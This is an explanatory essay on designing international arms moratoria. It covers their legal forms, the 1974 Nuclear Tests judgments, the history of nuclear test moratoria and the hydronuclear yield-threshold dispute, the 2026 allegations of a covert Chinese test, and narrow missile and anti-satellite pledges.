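# Designing an international arms moratorium: scope, exceptions, and whether to freeze or reverse existing capabilities

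## What a moratorium is and what its text must settle

In arms control, a moratorium is a suspension of a defined activity, declared by one state or agreed by several, that is intended to be temporary or at least open to review. It can cover almost any stage of a weapon's life, including testing, building, selling and deploying it. Governments have suspended the building of battleships and the explosion of nuclear devices, and campaigners now want them to suspend the most advanced AI development. *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, a 2024 paper by Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, published by RSIS in Singapore, gives several reasons for declaring one. A government may want to press its rivals to follow, show good faith before treaty talks, or save part of a treaty that has collapsed.

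A ban differs from a moratorium mainly in being meant to last. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because a suspension that governments keep renewing for thirty years looks much like a ban. A cap allows the activity up to a set limit. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads (Daase and Kuhn 2025, *The Foundations of Arms Control*, an introductory course for the European Union). A cap set above what a state already has leaves room for growth. A disarmament treaty requires states to give up existing weapons, and Daase and Kuhn treat complete elimination as a cap of zero. One agreement can combine these measures, for example by pausing production for ten years and scrapping a third of the stock during that time.

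### Legal forms and what each one binds

The simplest form is a unilateral declaration, in which a government announces that it will stop. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, count speed and flexibility among its advantages, since nobody has to negotiate. But the same flexibility lets the government resume as quickly as it stopped, and declarations of this kind usually come without agreed inspections. Rivals may also dismiss them as propaganda.

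Several governments can make parallel declarations, each in its own words. Bidgood and Revill think this helps states with different forces, because each can give up something suited to its own position. However, each state answers only for its own text, and Cleobury warns in an RSIS paper that differences in wording weaken the effect and cause disputes about meaning. Governments can avoid that by agreeing on one joint text and leaving it legally non-binding. Daase and Kuhn say they might do this because they are in a hurry, want to avoid a ratification fight at home, or want to keep the option of leaving. Lawyers are still working out what effect such texts have. Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions on non-legally binding agreements to the UN's International Law Commission in June 2026.

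The UN General Assembly can call for a moratorium by resolution. Under the UN Charter, its resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, so voting for one creates no legal duty for a state. A resolution does provide common wording and a public record of who supports it, which can matter to a government deciding whether to make its own declaration.

A treaty fully binds only its parties, and only once it is in force. Salmon (2011) sets out this rule in *1969 Vienna Convention*, a commentary on the law of treaties. States outside the treaty owe nothing under it without their consent. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. *Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention* describes this duty as vague, with no settled account of when a state breaches it. If a signatory of a production moratorium doubles its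 output in the months before ratification, other signatories can certainly complain, but it is much less clear whether they have a legal case.

### The 1974 Nuclear Tests judgments

Cleobury writes that moratoria bind politically and not legally. This is usually true, but a declaration can sometimes bind in law too. The leading authority is the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), decided by the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. Australia and New Zealand began separate proceedings on 9 May 1973 over French nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and the Court decided the two cases together. Australia asked the Court to find further atmospheric tests unlawful and to order France to stop. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and never appeared.

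French officials did, however, make public statements. On 8 June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's tests. Two days later the French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". On 25 July the president said at a press conference that he had made it clear this round would be the last. On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone remarked that he had left out "in the normal course of events", he agreed that he had.

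The Court held that France's public statements were legally binding. Australia's attorney-general had told the Senate in September that a plan to test underground the following year was different from an assurance never to test in the atmosphere again, and that in legal terms Australia had nothing. Under the Court's reasoning, a public declaration, spoken or written, binds a state that intends to be bound. The state needs to receive nothing in return, and other states need not accept the declaration or reply to it. The judges looked for that intention in the French statements as a whole, gave most weight to the president's, and presumed that the speakers had the disputed tests in mind. Since other states might rely on what France had said, good faith required France to honor it, and France had retained no arbitrary power to reconsider.

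The obligation was narrow, however. The judges held that when a state limits its own freedom of action, others must read its words restrictively, and that those words set the limits of the duty. France had promised to end only its atmospheric tests, explaining that its programme had reached the stage where it could continue underground. Daase and Kuhn observe that outsiders often cannot tell whether a unilateral measure comes from a wish for restraint or from technical and financial convenience. The French statements of 1974 openly gave the technical reason, and they still created a legal duty.

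The Court held by nine votes to six that the claim no longer had any object, because Australia now had what it wanted. It never ruled on whether the tests were lawful. *Word Made Law*, a journal comment on the decision, suggests that states might well have ignored an unfavourable ruling on that point. The interim measures the Court had ordered in June 1973 lapsed with the judgment, leaving Australia with France's promise and a provision allowing it to return to the Court if the basis of the judgment no longer held. New Zealand tried to use the same provision in August 1995, when France was about to resume testing underground. The 1974 case had been about atmospheric tests, however, and the judges dismissed the request within weeks as outside the provision, according to the United Nations' summary, *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995).

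The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) turned this reasoning into general rules. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind a state by virtue of their office, and other officials may do so within their own field. The declaration must be clear and specific. It creates no duties for other states unless they clearly accept them. The state may later withdraw it, but not arbitrarily, and three considerations bear on whether a withdrawal is arbitrary:

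- what the declaration itself provided about revocation;
- how far those to whom the state owes the duty have relied on it;
- how far circumstances have fundamentally changed.

Most political statements probably fall short of this standard. The Commission's commentary cites two later disputes, between Nicaragua and the United States and between Burkina Faso and Mali, in which the Court found no legal undertaking in the declarations before it. The wording of a declared moratorium therefore matters more than its modest form suggests. A government that says "We have no plans to test" has not committed itself to anything. If it says "We will not test before 2030 unless another state does," it has made a conditional commitment, and if it resumes testing because another state has tested, it has a good answer to the charge of acting arbitrarily.

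### From research to use

A weapon goes through development (research, design and building a prototype), testing, production, sometimes transfer to another country, deployment (placing the finished system where it can be used, or putting it into service) and use. The scope of a moratorium is the list of activities, objects and actors it covers. The choice of which steps to cover largely determines who has to give something up.

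A "sleeper" torpedo, invented here as an example, lies on the seabed for years and attacks ships when it receives a signal. A leading state owns 350 of them, 300 in depots and 50 on the seabed. A follower has a prototype ready for its first sea trial. A beginner has a few engineers and a computer model. A buyer has no arms industry and hopes to import the torpedoes.

| Step that stops | Who gives up most | Who can carry on | What an outsider can observe |
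|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The beginner and the follower | The leader, with 350 working weapons | Very little; the same workshops could be building survey robots |
| Testing | The follower, whose prototype stays unproven | The leader; the beginner, until it has something to test | Sea trials, from ships and underwater microphones |
| Production | The follower, once its design works; the leader, if it wants more | The leader with its stock; anyone who only designs and tests | The factory from outside; its output only with inspectors |
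| Transfer | The buyer, and the leader as a seller | Any state that builds for itself | Some shipments, if someone is looking for them |
| Deployment | The leader, which can add nothing to the seabed | Everyone, as long as the weapons stay in store | Ships laying weapons, perhaps; weapons already on the seabed, hardly |
| Use | Nobody, until there is a war | Everyone | The attack, though perhaps not the attacker |

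A rule that applies early in the chain restricts latecomers, who will suspect the leader of trying to stop them from catching up. A later rule is easier for the leader's rivals to accept but leaves large stocks within reach. Most arms control agreements have come late. Daase and Kuhn call the early kind preventive arms control and find it rare because states are reluctant to limit a technology that may still give them an advantage. They think the Outer Space Treaty, which prohibits placing weapons of mass destruction in space, is the only agreement still in force that can reasonably count as preventive.

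Tests are easier for outsiders to observe than preparation or production, which is a strong practical argument for suspending them, even when they are not what anyone fears most. Cleobury's RSIS paper points out that a nuclear or anti-satellite test would be an obvious breach, while a state could prepare for one in secret and then revoke its moratorium. It is also hard to know from outside whether a state has stopped making fissile material, the explosive ingredient of nuclear weapons. But if only tests are suspended, the dangerous work may continue at a step nobody is watching.

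### Terms for what exists and who may continue

A freeze stops states from adding to or improving their capabilities but lets them keep what they have. The leading state would keep its 350 torpedoes, and the follower would keep its untested prototype. Reversal requires states to reduce, dismantle or withdraw what they have. Grandfathering lets states keep systems that predate a cut-off date but bars new ones like them. It can be partial. For example, a text might let the 50 torpedoes on the seabed stay but require the leader to destroy the 300 in its depots. A future cut-off date gives states a reason to build quickly before it arrives. In a production ban, existing stocks are the weapons or material that states made before the ban began.

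An exception is an activity within the scope that the text allows, either automatically or by permission. A rule that every navy may keep five torpedoes for minesweeping practice is an automatic exception. If a navy must first ask a committee, which decides case by case, the permission is a waiver. The effect of waivers depends heavily on who sits on the committee and whether it ever refuses a request.

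Breakout is a quick move from apparent compliance to the prohibited capability. If the moratorium covers only deployment, breakout takes as long as the leader needs to load the depot torpedoes onto ships. If the leader has destroyed its stock and closed the factory, it may need years. Verification, the means by which parties check that others comply, is of little use unless it gives warning within that time. It can include satellites, exchanges of data and inspectors on site. Daase and Kuhn note that states tend to accept intrusive inspection only where they already trust each other somewhat, which is where they need it least.

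In proposals for an AI moratorium, training means creating or changing a model, and inference means running a finished one. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is measured by the total number it uses. A moratorium on training above a set number of FLOP would still let everyone run the models they already had, unless the text also covered inference. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary between proposals.

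### Four questions for any moratorium

The text of a moratorium must first settle what stops, including which steps, for which objects, and by whose definition. It must also settle who may continue, whether under an exception or because the text does not cover them, what happens to weapons, material or knowledge that already exist, and how the moratorium ends.

Drafters can set an end date, make the pause depend on another state's conduct, tie it to the start of a permanent treaty, or leave the end open. An open end gives a government flexibility but leaves its rivals unsure how long the pause will last, and Bidgood and Revill count a sudden reversal among the main dangers of unilateral measures. Cleobury, however, argues that a moratorium gains value the longer states keep to it, because breaking it does more political damage once others regard restraint as normal. He suggests that governments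 restate an old moratorium when doubts about it begin to grow.

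## Nuclear test moratoria and the dispute over what counts as a test

Governments have suspended nuclear tests several times since 1958. They have rarely agreed on how small a nuclear explosion must be to not count as a test, and at first they did not discuss it. Where the threshold lies can determine who is in breach. In February 2026 the United States accused China and Russia of breaking test moratoria that both say they are observing. The alleged explosions are so small that the international monitoring network may be unable to identify them.

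### The suspension of 1958 to 1961

The first suspension grew out of separate declarations. The Soviet Union announced a halt on 31 March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States and Britain still had their own series planned and kept testing. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, the day talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva, and Britain made a similar offer.

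All three states hurried to test before the moratorium began. The United States fired 37 devices in Nevada in the last seven weeks. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September and fired two more devices in November, after the talks had opened. Over the whole of 1958 the three states set off more than a hundred devices, a record at the time. The timing also suited the United States. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), an account published by the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, states that American hydrogen bomb design was by then well developed. The key tests behind later multiple-warhead and cruise missiles had already been done.

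The three governments never agreed on a common text, and none of them defined a test, set a minimum yield or provided for inspectors. France had promised nothing, and exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by the following spring. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, but on 29 December Eisenhower announced that the United States would consider itself free to resume from the new year, though it would give notice first. He added that in the meantime it would continue weapon research, development and "laboratory-type experiments".

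The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. It set off more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest ever, at some 50 megatons. Moscow blamed the Berlin crisis and the French tests, and the second reason roughly fit its promise of 1959. Eisenhower had already declared the United States free to test, so little remained of the moratorium for the Soviet Union to break, although Thorn and Westervelt call the resumption a surprise abrogation. The stronger complaint was that Soviet diplomats had kept negotiating in Geneva during the months it takes to prepare a series of that size. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but did not return to atmospheric testing until April 1962. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under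 water. They did not ban underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections.

### The hydronuclear experiments at Los Alamos

During the testing suspension, Los Alamos secretly detonated weapon assemblies containing plutonium or enriched uranium, and some of the detonations released nuclear energy. The laboratory carried them out for safety reasons.

A fission bomb uses conventional explosive to squeeze a core of fissile material until it can sustain a chain reaction. In early weapons, crews mostly kept the core apart from the explosive so that an accident could not set off a nuclear explosion. That became difficult, and sometimes impossible, with the boosted designs that the United States first tested in 1955. These contain a little deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen whose fusion releases extra neutrons and makes the fission far more efficient. Designers now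 had to ensure one-point safety, meaning that a fully assembled weapon would give no nuclear yield if its explosive went off at any single point, as it might in a plane crash. They could not predict this with the computers and physical models of the time, so they tested for it. More than a third of the 29 tests of boosted designs that Los Alamos conducted between 1955 and 1957 were safety tests, and the last series before the suspension was almost entirely about safety.

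In June 1959 two members of the design group, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported calculations suggesting that the outcome depended critically on which point detonated first. A weapon that had passed its test might have failed if the testers had chosen another point. This cast doubt on four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958, and the military halted some production and tightly restricted handling. The laboratory could add mechanical safety devices, which were unworkable in some important cases, or redesign the weapons, which seemed to require the tests that the United States had just given up.

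On 26 August 1959 Los Alamos proposed a way round this. It would detonate the explosive around a core with so little fissile material that no chain reaction could occur, then repeat the experiment with slightly more each time, stopping below an agreed maximum energy release. Such experiments are called hydronuclear because the core flows like a liquid under the pressure. The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, wanted assurance that the work was honest and consistent with national policy, and that the president understood its full implications, "whether announced or not announced".

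Eisenhower decided in September to go ahead. Officials made no announcement but kept one ready. On 18 December John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to Eisenhower that any nuclear yield would stay below the equivalent of one pound of high explosive. Bradbury then received a message dated 31 December, two days after the public remark about laboratory-type experiments. It told him that the president had approved and that, for the purposes of the moratorium, such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test".

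The team fired the first experiment on 12 January 1960 at a remote Los Alamos site. It fired eight more by 11 February, planning each from the previous result. A second series, with a different detonation point, ended on 15 March, and the team moved on to another weapon. By April it had answered the most urgent questions, and the highest nuclear release had been equivalent to about a thousandth of a pound, or half a gram, of explosive. It then used the method to study how fissile materials behave under compression. A later series, on a weapon about to enter production, reached about a hundredth of a pound and gave discouraging results. Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments in all, and its sister laboratory, Livermore, carried out fewer in Nevada. The highest yield, four-tenths of a pound, came from a modified unboosted design in June 1961. The programme ended when the Soviet tests began.

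Its practical value depended on whether a safer design happened to have been tested at full yield before the suspension. Los Alamos had tested one for one of the doubtful weapons, so it could modify the stockpile with confidence. For the weapon not yet in production, the experiments showed what a safe design would look like, but nobody knew how well it would explode, so that design had to wait until testing resumed.

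### A safety exception or a private redefinition

The experiments' purpose and small scale give their defenders a strong case. The weapons were in service, and the fault could have killed a great many people. In 1966 a B-52 crashed at Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosive in at least one of its bombs detonated and scattered plutonium. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the modification. That figure comes from the laboratory itself, but it is hard to dispute that the modification reduced the risk. The experiments also did little to help the United States develop new weapons, because boosting begins only at yields far above any the programme produced. Herbert Scoville, a well-known opponent of nuclear testing, later accepted that they had not been bomb tests.

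However, Scoville's reason was that the experiments had produced no nuclear yield, and some of them had. The programme also expanded beyond the original problem. The compression data were only indirectly linked to safety, and one-point safety was mainly a problem with boosted weapons, so it is unclear why the largest experiment used an unboosted one. Thorn and Westervelt themselves count the preservation of skills that the United States needed when it resumed full testing as a benefit of the work. A rival would want a moratorium to erode those skills.

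Secrecy was the more serious defect. Eisenhower's officials decided among themselves that the safety experiments fell outside the moratorium, without asking the Soviet Union to accept an exception, and they promised only the president that they would keep to the one-pound limit. If Soviet scientists had privately exempted experiments of up to ten tons, the United States would have had no agreed text to cite against them and probably no way to detect the experiments.

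The safety need was real, at least for the first series, but the ruling still redefined what counted as a test. A public notice of the one-pound limit would have been more honest, but it would also have invited the Soviet Union to claim the same allowance, and no one could have checked whether it kept to the limit. Thorn and Westervelt conclude instead that a country relying on nuclear weapons "can get into serious trouble during a testing moratorium".

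### Why the threshold matters

*Hydronuclear Testing or a Comprehensive Test Ban?*, which the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wrote during the later treaty talks, explains the physics. When a nucleus splits it releases neutrons, which can split others. Let k be the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. If k is below one, the reaction dies out, and the assembly is subcritical. If k is above one, it is supercritical and the number of neutrons grows exponentially:

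N = N₀e^(αt), where α = (k − 1)/τ

Here N₀ is the number of neutrons at the start, t is the time elapsed and τ is the average time between fissions, about a hundred-millionth of a second. In an idealised bomb with four kilograms of plutonium, the total energy released is equivalent to 0.2 kilograms of TNT after 38 of these intervals, four kilograms after 41 and 300 tons after 52, which is roughly where boosting begins. In a hydronuclear experiment, scientists remove enough material to keep k below one or barely above it.

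The only natural physical boundary is therefore k = 1. Any other limit is a chosen point on a steep curve. Thorn and Westervelt propose that a nuclear explosion should mean a release of fission energy at least comparable to that of high explosive, weight for weight. For the four-kilogram core, this gives a limit of about four kilograms of TNT, almost nine times what Eisenhower approved. Their definition is reasonable as ordinary English, but it would allow a state to run small supercritical chain reactions indefinitely.

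Different yield limits would also favor different states. According to the Natural Resources Defense Council, hydronuclear tests can help develop the whole range of unboosted weapons, including a first implosion bomb of 10 to 30 kilotons, but they cannot reliably show how a new boosted weapon will perform. A limit of a few pounds of TNT equivalent would therefore give some help to a state developing its first weapon but little to one improving a modern arsenal. A limit of 300 tons would favor states that have boosted designs to check.

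### From Carter's 100 pounds to Gorbachev's pause

The question came up again in the late 1970s, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a comprehensive ban. Thorn and Westervelt recall that American officials argued over it interminably. The officials decided that a treaty should allow experiments like those at Los Alamos, conducted underground in Nevada, with a yield limit of 100 pounds. That was 100 times Eisenhower's limit and 250 times the highest yield in the Los Alamos programme. Those secret experiments shaped much of the debate, though most of the people taking part had never heard of them. The talks ended in 1980 without a treaty, so nobody found out whether the other two governments would have accepted the 100-pound limit in a final text.

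Mikhail Gorbachev tried a public unilateral pause instead. In July 1985 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and would extend the pause if the United States joined. He extended it several times even though the Reagan administration refused to join. The administration said that the Soviet Union had just completed an intensive test series, that a halt would be hard to verify, and that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons safe and reliable and to develop new ones. The United States tested more than 20 times during the Soviet pause.

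Safety, which had been a reason for small experiments during a moratorium in 1960, helped the United States justify staying out of one in 1985. Gorbachev made progress on verification in 1986 by allowing American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council to install seismometers near the main Soviet test site. That December, he warned that he would end the pause after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February.

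The Soviet Union carried out its last test on 24 October 1990. Gorbachev declared a new one-year moratorium in October 1991, which Russia extended. France stopped testing in April 1992 but tested again in 1995 and 1996.

### The safety tests that the 1992 law allowed

Congress imposed the US moratorium through a law of October 1992, usually known by the names of its sponsors, Senators Hatfield, Exon and Mitchell. The law suspended testing for nine months, then allowed at most 15 tests before the end of September 1996. Most of these were to check new safety features, and a few were for reliability and for Britain, which used the Nevada site. After September 1996, the United States could not test unless another state did.

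This exception was far better written than the one of 1960 because it publicly specified the purposes, the number of tests and the closing date. It may have been unnecessary, since President Clinton extended the suspension in July 1993 and carried out none of the 15 tests it allowed. The last American test was in September 1992.

The law still left room for argument about whether it banned very small experiments. The Natural Resources Defense Council maintained that it already prohibited hydronuclear tests. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which appears to have met the law's condition for ending the permanent ban, but successive presidents kept the moratorium anyway.

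### How the treaty talks arrived at zero

Formal negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in Geneva in January 1994. According to the Natural Resources Defense Council, the American strategy then was to leave "nuclear test" undefined and to treat hydronuclear tests as permissible if any other country conducted one. The group warned that a hydronuclear programme in one weapon state would encourage the rest to follow, and that keeping test sites open for these experiments would make the treaty harder to verify. It thought the experiments would do very little to improve the safety of existing weapons.

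The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) privately discussed what yield to permit. Published accounts differ in detail, but broadly, the United States wanted to allow about four pounds, Britain about 100 pounds, Russia about ten tons and France perhaps 300 tons. China, which had conducted the fewest tests of the five, would accept a ban on any release of nuclear energy from a weapon test but wanted an exception for peaceful explosions.

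| Energy released (TNT equivalent) | In pounds | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 pounds | 0.4 | Highest yield in the Los Alamos experiments |
| 1 pound | 1 | Limit that Eisenhower approved |
| 4 pounds | 4 | US position early in the treaty talks |
| 100 pounds | 100 | US decision under Carter; British position in the 1990s |
| 10 tons | about 22,000 | Russian position in the 1990s |
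| 300 tons | about 660,000 | Approximate French position; roughly where boosting begins |
| 500 tons | about 1.1 million | Roughly the smallest explosion that the monitoring system can currently identify |

A compromise yield limit would have satisfied nobody. A few pounds was too low for France and Russia, and states without nuclear weapons would not have regarded a treaty allowing 300 tons as a comprehensive ban. In the summer of 1995 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, found no persuasive case that hydronuclear tests would help detect small changes in the performance of American weapons. France endorsed a complete ban on 10 August, while preparing a final series of tests in the Pacific, and Clinton did the same the next day. Britain, Russia and China agreed over the following year. Clinton said, however, that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if he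 could no longer certify a weapon type essential to the American deterrent.

Negotiators took longer to settle the question of peaceful nuclear explosions. Both superpowers had experimented with using them for digging and mining, and China wanted to preserve the option, but such explosions also provide weapon data. In June 1996 China accepted a clause that lets a review conference consider the matter if a party asks, ten years or more after the treaty enters into force. Any change would need consensus and then an amendment, so the clause gives parties only the right to raise the subject.

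The finished treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define a nuclear explosion or set a yield limit. The negotiators agreed that the ban covers every self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, whether for weapons or peaceful purposes, according to *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026), a paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control specialists. This zero-yield standard prohibits hydronuclear experiments that go supercritical and allows those that stay subcritical.

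Critics in the US Senate later objected that Russia might not have accepted this standard, since the treaty does not state it. Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, testified in 1999 that Russia and the other nuclear powers had categorically accepted it. His testimony is strong evidence, though an explicit provision in the treaty would have been stronger. The drafters omitted a definition because they thought it would invite argument over borderline cases, but the omission led to argument over what the negotiating record showed.

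The treaty has never entered into force. All 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear technology must ratify it first, and nine have not, including the United States and China. In the meantime, the five nuclear powers have each observed a moratorium they declared separately, so a state could in principle claim that its own covers less than the treaty does. Signatories also have the duty, described earlier, not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

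### What a state can still do, and whom the ban favours

Weapons research has continued without nuclear explosions. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use high explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and measure how the metal behaves. The treaty permits this, as TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes. Scientists can also study other materials under extreme pressure, take ageing weapons apart, and run computer simulations that they check against data from past explosions. Rusten reports that the US energy and defence secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that the country has no scientific, technical or military need to resume testing. Thorn and Westervelt predicted in 1987 that design expertise would eventually disappear under a permanent ban. Thirty years of certification are evidence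 against that prediction, though few people who designed a weapon and saw it tested are still working.

All these methods work best for a state with a large archive of test data. States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, and the United States was responsible for more than half. China carried out 45, about half of them in the atmosphere, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). During the treaty talks, India argued that the ban discriminated against latecomers because it stopped them from exploding devices while the leading states kept improving theirs in laboratories. India refused to sign and tested two years later.

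Rusten, writing from the American side, also concludes that the United States and Russia have the most data and would lose most from a general return to testing, while China would have much more to gain. Schneider (2026), in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*, written for the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy, complains that the end of testing in 1992 froze the performance of American weapons. This is compatible with Rusten's view, because a test ban freezes what a state can learn from explosions, and a state that has conducted a thousand tests stops at a much higher level than one that has conducted 45. Schneider's argument becomes powerful only if China has been testing in secret, because China would then have kept learning from explosions after the United States stopped.

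How much China could have learned depends on the yield. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that explosions below 100 tons could help with safety and with low-yield unboosted weapons. Between 100 tons and a kiloton, a state could pursue better implosion designs. An experiment barely above criticality would be useful for safety, correcting some computer models and validating some unboosted designs. Hidden tests of several hundred tons would be a serious matter, whereas tests of a few pounds would give China little help in modernising its arsenal.

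### Testing "on an equal basis"

At the end of October 2025, President Trump posted that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, so he might have meant tests of delivery systems. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an episode of their arms control podcast, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests the weapons themselves. The energy secretary said within days that the tests would be "non-critical", which suggested that they would not involve nuclear explosions.

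The State Department later gave a different explanation. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that violated their moratoria. In the speech, circulated as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), he repeated an existing charge that Russia had conducted supercritical tests, but gave no dates or yields. He accused China of "one such yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020, without giving its yield, and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. On 17 February his colleague Christopher Yeaw indicated that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026).

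On this reading, "equal basis" means that the United States may do what it believes its rivals are doing. That is close to the position the Natural Resources Defense Council attributed to American negotiators in the 1990s. The condition is clear, but applying it depends on somebody establishing what the rivals have done. Russia has a similar condition in its own moratorium and says it will refrain from testing as long as the United States does. If the United States tested in response to a Chinese explosion that never happened, Russia's condition for refraining would still be broken.

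### The evidence for 22 June 2020

The test-ban treaty's organisation in Vienna (CTBTO) already runs most of the planned monitoring network, including seismic stations and detectors for radioactive particles. Its head, Robert Floyd, first said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion. On 17 February, a fuller statement from CTBTO (2026) reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the size the network can identify as explosions, which is equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Floyd said it was impossible to assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

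The location does not settle the matter either. The CTBTO's coordinates put the two events roughly 60 kilometres apart. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese foreign policy institute JIIA, puts both well over 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site. But positions for such weak events are uncertain. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, independently found a small signal from the Lop Nur region and said it could not locate the source precisely. The wave pattern could fit an explosion, but an earthquake can produce a similar one, especially when observations come from a single good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

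American officials say China muffled the blast by decoupling, which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock. JIIA reports a NORSAR estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes for the events. According to the National Academies study that Liang cites, decoupling in hard rock, the kind China used at Lop Nur, might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If this was a decoupled explosion and the estimate assumes no decoupling, the true yield could have been 60 to 600 tonnes, a range that includes the yields DiNanno said China was preparing for. The accusation is therefore possible, but this calculation doesn't show that there was an explosion at all. According to the same study, a state also could not be sure in advance how well decoupling would work.

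IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* quotes an analysis of satellite images by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found nothing conclusive for or against the charge. The United States may have intelligence that it has not released, but the public evidence does not prove the allegation.

China calls the charge against it groundless. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs statement *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), Ambassador Li Song accused Washington of fabricating a pretext for its own tests. He cited Floyd's first statement as proof, but the absence of an identifiable explosion above 500 tonnes does not rule out one of 50 tonnes. Russia also rejects the charge against it, according to a November 2026 report in the Russian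 newspaper Kommersant, *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*.

### Checking for zero

An outside seismometer cannot distinguish a subcritical experiment from one that releases nuclear energy equivalent to a pound of TNT. Zero yield is therefore the hardest standard to verify from a distance, although it is the clearest in physical terms. The CTBTO cannot carry out on-site inspections until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force, when its parties will be able to request them.

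Rusten proposes voluntary measures at the old test sites, where the United States, Russia and China all still do weapons-related work. States could install standard neutron detectors beside an experiment to show whether a self-sustaining chain reaction had occurred. The head of the US nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, publicly proposed something similar in 2023. Without such measures, even innocent work can cause suspicion. Russia has questioned chemical explosions that the NNSA set off in a Nevada tunnel in 2023 and 2024 to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. The agency carried out another such experiment on 30 September 2026 (NNSA 2026).

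American and Chinese officials discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear laboratories during 2026. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reports that the Chinese side first raised the idea and that the United States would be open to including test sites. The talks were informal, and China still refuses to discuss limits on its arsenal.

No government has acknowledged a nuclear test since North Korea's in 2017. On 9 October 2026, Daryl Kimball said that no state was openly violating the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). In November a Russian envoy urged nuclear states to keep their moratoria but thought it too optimistic to rule out a return to testing (Digi24, *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*). That month Trump, Xi and Putin promised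 a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, in a declaration that The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) describes as symbolic.

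## Moratoria on one step: deploying missiles and testing anti-satellite weapons

The nuclear test moratoria stop only testing and do not restrict design, production or deployment. Governments have made equally narrow pledges about other weapons. The Soviet Union in 1982 and Russia in 2019 promised to stop deploying certain missiles without clearly promising to stop building them, and in 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct one kind of anti-satellite test. Each time, rivals complained that the government making the promise gave up very little. The complaint was mostly fair, but outsiders can check the anti-satellite pledge far more easily than they could check the two missile pledges.

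### Brezhnev's halt of 1982

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile ballistic missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO had no land-based missile in Europe with a comparable range. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in five European countries starting in 1983, and to try to negotiate limits on such weapons in the meantime. *NATO Nuclear Forces* (Sloan 1981), a briefing for the US Congress, lists 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, each with one warhead.

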